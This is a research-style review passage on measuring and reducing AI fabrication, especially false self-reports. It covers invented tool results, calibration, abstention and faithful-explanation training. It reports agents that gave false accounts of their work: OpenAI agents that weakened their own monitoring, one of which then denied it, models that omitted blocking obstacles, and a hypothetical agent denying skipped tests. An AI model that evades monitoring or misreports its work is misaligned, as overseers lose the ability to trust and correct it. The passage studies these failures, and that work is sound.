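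Commercial models made no tool call in 469 of these runs, and in 462 of those 469 the model wrote the action and the final answer together. If the software had cut the text off after the action and run the tool, the same models would often have had a real result to report. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a more standard interface. The models are still partly at fault, because they wrote answers as if a tool had returned a result when their text contained none.

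Here too, the rate depends on the denominator. A judge model, which caught more cases than the rule behind the 42.5% figure, found invented tool results in about 14% of runs for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so a user would see them about equally often with either model. But the rates differ widely among runs with no tool call. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 of its 200 runs and invented a result in 29 of those (24%). GPT-4.1-mini made no call in only 30 runs but invented a result in 28 of them (93%).

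Gurram's study also shows why the log is important. Three people graded 100 of the runs using a description of each task, without seeing the tools' true output. They disagreed with a log-based check on 18 runs, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. A crude text-matching score put Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ordinary runs at 63.4%, while the log-based check put it at 5.6%.

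All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, and the rates apply only to this software. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the invented results. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, they appeared in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

### False denials and omissions

Much stronger agents also give false accounts of what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rank them among its most severe.

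A false denial differs from both fabricating an event and omitting one. Suppose a user asks an agent to run ten tests, and it runs only eight because a file is missing. If it reports that all ten passed, it has fabricated two results. If the user asks whether it skipped any and it says no, that is a false denial. If it reports that the tests it ran passed but doesn't mention the missing file, that is an omission.

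Investigators can use the log to refute the first two statements. Both count towards a fabrication rate, but they may have different causes. An agent might deny an action because it no longer has the record, because it doesn't interpret the question as covering what it did, or because it is concealing something. The second explanation is possible, since OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, but a log isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Knowing whether the agent still had the record of its actions in its context when it answered would help.

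The fabrication rate excludes omissions, and to score an omission, someone has to judge what the user needed to know. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* describes an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for honest confessions.

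A model could thus lower its fabrication rate by reporting less, without telling users any more about what went wrong.

### What nobody counted

The Replit, Grok and OpenAI incidents show that agents give false accounts of their work, but not how often. Lemkin didn't count the agent's true statements over many days of work with it, and nobody knows how many of Grok's answers about itself that week were right. Journalists report striking cases, and OpenAI can disclose only the false denials it catches. An agent that misreports its actions once in a million sessions could produce a more famous incident than one that does so every day. Nobody counted errors about the world in the same sessions either, so the incidents can't show which kind of error is more common.

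One field report, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, does give a rough total against which to measure false claims. It describes Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possible lies. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. But the report counts false claims about the world together with false claims about the agents' own work.

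Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, kept a record of one session in which Claude Fable 5 helped him write his paper. The model presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the paper and one of its scripts, all in the same confident tone. This is a useful warning against trusting sentences because the numbers around them are accurate. But none of the three claims was about the model itself, and Sánchez doesn't estimate a rate from this one session.

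Gurram recorded both invented tool use and wrong values in the same runs, but the categories don't separate the two kinds of fabrication. Each run received only one label, so a run labelled as invented tool use didn't also count as a wrong value. Many wrong values also weren't inventions. For example, if the software changed London to Manchester, an agent that accurately reported the temperature the tool returned gave a wrong answer about London.

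Sethi and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison, because a fabricated balance is a claim about the world and a false reason for refusing is usually a claim about the model's own abilities or permissions. With a neutral prompt, the percentages for Gemini correspond to 58 fabricated values and 12 false reasons in 688 replies. The model could give a false reason only when it withheld the value. But among the roughly 630 replies without a fabricated value, about 2% gave a false reason, while 8% of all replies fabricated a value. When the prompt told Gemini to rely on the tool, it fabricated 96 values and gave one false reason.

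By this count, the model fabricated more about the world than about itself. But the study covered only one model, from 2025, and one narrow kind of self-report. The two categories also overlap. An agent asked to look up a balance might reply "The current balance is $4,182.30" when its tool never returned that figure. The reply makes a claim about the account, but it also implies that the agent found the figure there. The balance could be checked against the bank's records, and the implied lookup against the tool's log.

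## Training and checking each kind of claim

A developer could also use the bank's records and the tool's log as training data, rewarding an agent for giving balances that match the records and, separately, for giving accounts of its tool calls that match the log. Training a model can't change facts about the world, such as the capital of Australia, but it can change how often the model gives in to users and what drives its decisions, so a self-report that was true when training began may be false by the time it ends.

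### Rewarding honest confidence

The Brier score, described earlier as a way to measure calibration, can also serve as a penalty during training. Suppose a model answers a factual question and gives a probability q that its answer is right, while the actual probability is p. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p. So the model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

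Some penalties that look just as sensible don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with a 70% chance of being right would get an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so training with that penalty would teach it to be overconfident.

The Brier score also can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by always giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Adding one point for each right answer prevents this. If p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, the expected reward becomes p² − (q − p)², which is still highest when q = p but also rises with the model's accuracy.

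Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a version in which the model states its chance of success before it answers. Researchers then have it answer the same question many times and compare the stated chance with the share of right answers. Pres and colleagues report that Mehul Damani, one of their co-authors, and others have trained models with an objective of this kind, and that the models' stated uncertainty became a faithful summary of how they went on to perform. They also cite evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.)

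Calibration training requires scoring the model's confidence against correct answers, so it works only on factual questions about the world whose answers someone already has.

### Credit for abstention

Developers can also give credit for "I don't know". In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of announcing this credit in the prompt, without any training. They told models that a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4. Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 70% sure. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

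Zong and colleagues then made the models give a best guess for every question they had declined. This shows whether a model declined the questions it would have got wrong or just declined many questions. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. The fabrication rates are calculated from the published shares of answered questions and wrong answers.

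| Method | Questions answered | Fabrication rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question with no further instructions | 97% | 95% | 1% |
| Tell the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 8% | 53% |
| Keep only the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 29% | 18% |
| Announce payoffs, ask for confidence and list principles | 56% | 31% | 19% |

Simply instructing the model to say "I don't know" produced by far the lowest fabrication rate, but the model then did not answer more than half of the questions it would otherwise have got right. Given the same instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

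For GPT-5 mini, filtering answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than announcing the payoffs. Averaged over three models, though, the full prompt was better at getting models to abstain when they would have been wrong. Zong and colleagues measured this as the share of wrong answers a model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. The full prompt improved this figure by 28.7% over the best alternative under which models answered as many questions.

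Training can reduce fabrication more than a prompt can, but as described earlier, it works less well on errors caused by real associations, such as Llama-3-8B's mistake about Barack Obama's birthplace.

### Training on measured behaviour

Researchers can label a question about a model's own behaviour by running the model. Zeng and colleagues built a training set this way from about 100 public datasets, excluding the four they used for testing. They had a second language model edit each question, either to change the target model's answer or to leave it unchanged. The target model then answered both versions several times, and the label recorded whether its usual answer changed. The second model's edits often failed to have the intended effect, so the software sent those edits back to it for revision.

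Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these tasks raised the average skill score of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and it also worked on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from better formatting. Training gave a 0.5-point bonus for a readable reply and at most 1 point for its content, and the benchmark gives unreadable replies the worst possible score.

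When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama on one task and tested it on the others, it improved in many cases but not all. Supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, did worse, and performance collapsed on types of question that the training hadn't included. In another experiment, models learned to predict how a judge would rate their conduct in a long simulated conversation after a change partway through. This training raised the benchmark scores of Llama and GPT-OSS-20B but lowered Qwen3-8B's.

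The trained models didn't consistently predict themselves better than others could, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as being the model whose behavior is predicted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result from a stricter test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect each model's own answers, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Training improved predictions even for prompts from a new source. But after the same training, a model predicted the other's answers just as well as the other model did itself.

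A developer who only wants accurate predictions about a model can get them from a separate predictor. Training that predictor doesn't change the model.

### The moving target

*Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to agree, then asked each to predict this tendency in 40 categories left out of the training. It also measured the tendency again after fine-tuning, because the training might have changed it.

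| Model | Match with its own behaviour before training | Match with its new behaviour after training | Match with its old behaviour after training | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

The matches are correlations between predictions and measured behaviour. All four models predicted themselves better after training, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. This is clearest in Qwen, whose predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). The researchers say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. By these figures, that description suits Qwen better, because Llama's predictions matched its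 new behaviour more closely than its old behaviour.

The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of one kind of statement, and a developer trains it to report 60%. If the training lowers the rate to 45%, the report becomes false. The developer can measure the new rate and train again, but that may change the rate again. The process succeeds when a round of training leaves the model behaving as the training data described. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so one round was nearly enough.

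Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behaviour more typical. The fine-tuning raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about 0.29 specific to Gemma. For Llama, the same subtraction leaves only 0.09. There was no consistent gain in predicting academic accuracy or giving in to users.

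Training a model to predict single answers hardly helped it predict its general tendencies. Llama's accuracy on single answers in new categories rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Decision weights

A model's reasons are harder to label than its behaviour, unless researchers choose the reasons themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did so by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training examples contained the characters' choices but never the weights.

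The researchers then estimated each model's actual weights from new choices, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. Versions of the two models without this training reported weights that barely correlated with the actual ones (0.10 and −0.01), while the correlation for the trained models was about 0.5.

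Training on accurate self-reports raised these correlations to about 0.75, as described earlier. Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether this second round of training helped with preferences they hadn't planted. They asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

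Common sense may have helped in this last test, since a model's guess at what Jean Valjean would like probably resembles anyone else's. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to use the scale properly. The researchers take no position on whether the models introspect. The prompt always required five numbers, so the experiment measures accuracy but can't show whether a model would answer "I don't know" instead of guessing a weight.

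### Internal features

Researchers can also take labels from the methods they use to study a network's internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What sort of text activates a given internal pattern?
- If researchers replaced part of the model's activations with those from another prompt, would its output change, and to what?
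- If they removed a hint from the prompt, would its answer change, and to what?

For the second kind of claim, researchers might give the model "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether it now continues with "Italy". The next table shows how often each model gave a completely correct answer about Qwen3-8B.

| Question | Qwen3-8B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen3-8B without training |
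|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half involved a change. Training helped, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Training a model on its own patterns also took far less data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores for describing its own patterns.

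Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* offers a simpler explanation for such results. A model's activations are already in the format that its own network processes, while another model first has to learn to translate them. Two of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's patterns about as well as the model itself did. For descriptions of complete activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50 out of 100 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13, but the larger model's score rose to 34 when the researchers trained the translation step in advance.

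The translation argument is weaker for the hint questions, which contain only text. On those questions, Li and colleagues found a large advantage for the model itself, but *Would this change your answer?* found none.

Li and colleagues keep the target model fixed and train a copy of it to give the explanations, so training doesn't change the model being explained. But because the copy describes the original model, its answers are self-reports only in a loose sense. The labels are also imperfect. An automated method wrote the training descriptions of internal patterns, and by one measure the trained copy's own descriptions were better.

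### Faithful explanations

People who ask for a reason usually want a plain sentence that names what mattered. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to give such explanations by adding a word to a question and checking whether the answer changed. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked about Jordan's motive, a model might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wants to take credit, and a faithful explanation of that answer should mention the secrecy.

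The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the word when the word changed the answer, or omits it when it didn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the two cases, so a model that always or never mentions the word averages a reward of 0.5, with zero correlation between mention and influence.

One of the two training methods compared, supervised training on yes-or-no questions about influence, taught both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to recognise, when asked directly, whether a word had changed their answer, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But the models still failed to mention the word when they explained their answers, and often wrote that it hadn't affected their decision.

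Reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. On balanced data with evenly split errors, a correlation of 0.54 means that mention and influence agreed in about 77% of cases. The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less context. On hints about someone's opinion, which the training hadn't included, Llama's correlation was only 0.18, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

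Cheah and colleagues point out that their results, too, are affected by training changing the decisions that the model is learning to describe. They recorded which words were influential before training and didn't update the record, so some of the gain may come from models changing their decisions to fit the old labels. Zeng and colleagues tested this in their own training by updating the labels as the model changed, and found that it made no significant difference. The effect may be small when training changes the model only slightly.

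In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used supervised training instead. For each text a model had classified, they removed one word at a time and found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name this word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would reverse the answer.

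In Doi and colleagues' test, an explanation passed if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2 on sentiment classification, training raised the pass rate for explanations that name a word from 14% to 26%. That is close to the 30% pass rate of the words in the training data, which was itself low because often no single word decides the answer. Training on the correct classifications without explanations left the pass rate at 14%, so the gain came from the explanations. Training on one style of explanation also improved the others. The models are old and small, but this transfer is encouraging, since a model that had only memorised a format shouldn't show it.

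### Confessions about past actions

Logs can supply many labels for claims about past actions with little effort. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with confessions trained a model on this kind of claim by rewarding it for honestly admitting bad behaviour.

Suppose an agent gets a point for passing all its tests, skips two of them, and loses the point if it admits this. Training would then teach it to deny skipping them. To prevent this, the confession needs a separate score that depends only on whether it is true and doesn't affect the task score. With a complete log, a grader can catch nearly every false claim about a tool call, so a false confession or denial seldom raises the score. The grader can't use the log to check claims about work that leaves no entry, such as reading a document carefully.

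The training data also has to include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Otherwise the model can maximise its reward by confessing every time.

### Consistency and truth

Pres and colleagues argue that much of this training has the same structure. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, but Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of responses by how consistent they are with each other, including whether a model's description of itself matches what it does. The model's stated confidence should match the share of its answers that are right, its stated reason should match what happens when that reason is removed, and it should refuse when it has predicted that it will.

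For most questions about a model itself, the model's description is true if it fits its behaviour, so a developer can check it without knowing anything about the outside world. Consistency is much weaker evidence for answers about the world. A model could always answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and correctly predict that it will, but still be wrong. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is a special case because it requires an outside source of right answers.

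A developer can also achieve consistency by changing the model's behaviour to fit its description. If a model claims that it never gives in to users, the developer can train it to stand firm instead of training it to admit that it gives in. That may be better for users, and it makes use of the fact that training can change the behaviour being described. But a model that avoids specifics will also rarely contradict itself, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also cite work in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

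If the two kinds of training share a structure, one might improve the other. Zeng and colleagues tested transfer among several tasks, including SELF-ACCURACY, in which a model estimates its chance of answering correctly, much as it does in calibration training. Transfer among the tasks was uneven, so a developer can't assume that a model trained to judge its accuracy will also describe its habits better. The narrow gains in *Strangers to Themselves* support the same conclusion. Cheah and colleagues warn that training for faithful explanations might affect calibration, though they don't measure this.

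### A check and a control for each kind

However a model is trained, it still has to be tested on claims it wasn't trained on. Each kind of question about the model itself needs its own check, plus a control for answers that are right by luck or would be right for almost any model.

| Kind of self question | Check | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and training | Compare the answer with the developer's documents | Hide the question in a story or another task, and ask similar models the same thing about this one |
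| Behaviour and ability | Run the model many times | Ask about AI agents in general, use other models' average behaviour, and train another model on the same record |
| Reasons for an answer | Add or remove the suspected cause | Include causes that made no difference, and swap in another model's explanation |
| Present internal state | Change the activations and keep the text the same | Include trials without a change, strange prompts without a change, and unrelated questions whose answer is no |
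| Past actions | Compare the answer with the log | Include sessions that went well, and give another model the same transcript |

Some controls detect answers that are right by luck. A model that always mentions the planted cause will look faithful unless the test also includes causes that made no difference. Other controls detect generic answers, such as a prediction that would fit any chatbot. Such an answer may be true, but it doesn't show how the model differs from others, which matters, for example, when choosing between two models for a sensitive task.

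### Shared computation

These checks work only for reports that someone can compare with a record. For other reports, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes looking at the network. If a report is grounded in the decision it describes, the same parts of the network should contribute to both.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on choices for fictitious characters, as Plunkett and colleagues had done, and saved the model at two stages. At the earlier stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At the later stage, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so its reports had come to match its choices closely without any training on reports.

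They then taught each version the preferences of new characters, one at a time, by training a small add-on to the network. Discarding unclear cases left 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character from the same data and chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the add-on contributed to its decisions and how much to its reports. They compared the two sets of contributions on a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern.

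The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The preferences seem to have been stored too late in the network for the reporting process to use them. Another experiment supports this. Qwen3-14B didn't report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

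The method is still a weak test of whether a particular model is faithful. Scores varied so much within the faithful group that, if they are roughly normally distributed, a faithful model would score higher than an unfaithful one in only about 82% of random comparisons. The researchers claim only to tell the groups apart and consider a low score poor evidence that a particular model is unfaithful. A model might even report correctly through an unrelated process, so that its report is accurate but not grounded. The 32 pairs are also less independent than they seem. All the faithful models share one underlying version of Qwen and all the unfaithful ones share another, so some of the difference in scores could come from the versions themselves.

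### Tools that read activations

Another approach is to train a second model to read the first one's activations and describe them in words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* mentions one such tool, Activation Oracles, which answers questions about a set of activations. A tool like this could check a report without relying on the model that made it.

But the tool is also a language model, and it can make things up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that such tools can pass some standard tests without access to the target model's internals. If the prompt mentions a patient with chest pain, a tool can guess that the activations have something to do with the heart. It therefore needs the same kind of control as the model it checks. Researchers should also run it without the activations, or with activations from a different prompt, and count only how much more it gets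 right with the correct ones.

### A proposal for a matched test

None of these methods compares how often a model fabricates about itself with how often it fabricates about the world. The following design would, but it is a proposal and not a published method.

Researchers could take six models of similar ability and measure a few hundred facts about each, such as how often it gives up a right answer in each academic subject, which planted causes changed its answers, and what its logs contain. They could then put every question to all six models. "How often does Model A give up a right answer about history?" is a self question for Model A and a world question for the other five, but the fact and the answer key are the same for all six. A second set of world questions should cover ordinary facts, since models may be unusually bad at any question about AI systems.

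Four rules would keep the comparison fair:

- **Equal difficulty:** In a pilot, researchers make the models guess every answer, as Zong and colleagues did for declined questions. They then choose self and world questions that each model guesses correctly equally often, and confirm the match with new answers.
- **The same way out:** Every prompt offers the same option to abstain, in the same words and with the same payoffs. For numerical answers, the same margin of error counts as right.
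- **No trained answers:** The test leaves out the model's name and maker, whether it has experiences, and anything else for which developers are likely to have trained a set reply.
- **The same information:** If a self question comes with a transcript or a record of past behaviour, so does the matching world question.

The researchers would then compare each model's fabrication rates across the kinds of claim. If a model fabricates more about itself than about ordinary facts, but no more than it does about other models, the cause would be the subject matter rather than self-description.

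The fabrication rate counts only answers that were not correct, so those determine how large the test has to be. Suppose the true rates are 40% for world questions and 50% for self questions, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions uses the values 1.96 and 0.84 for these two requirements:

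n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

Each model would therefore have to produce about 385 answers of each kind that were not correct. If it gets 60% of the questions right, that takes about 960 self questions and 960 world questions. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% versus 45%, takes about 1,530 such answers of each kind. For a model that rarely fabricates, like Gemini 4 Argon, telling 4% from 8% takes about 550 of each kind.

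These figures assume that every answer comes from a different question. Asking the same question in five wordings gives less information than asking five different questions, because a model that makes up an answer to one wording will often do the same for the others. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the researchers need three times as many answers, about 1,155 of each kind.
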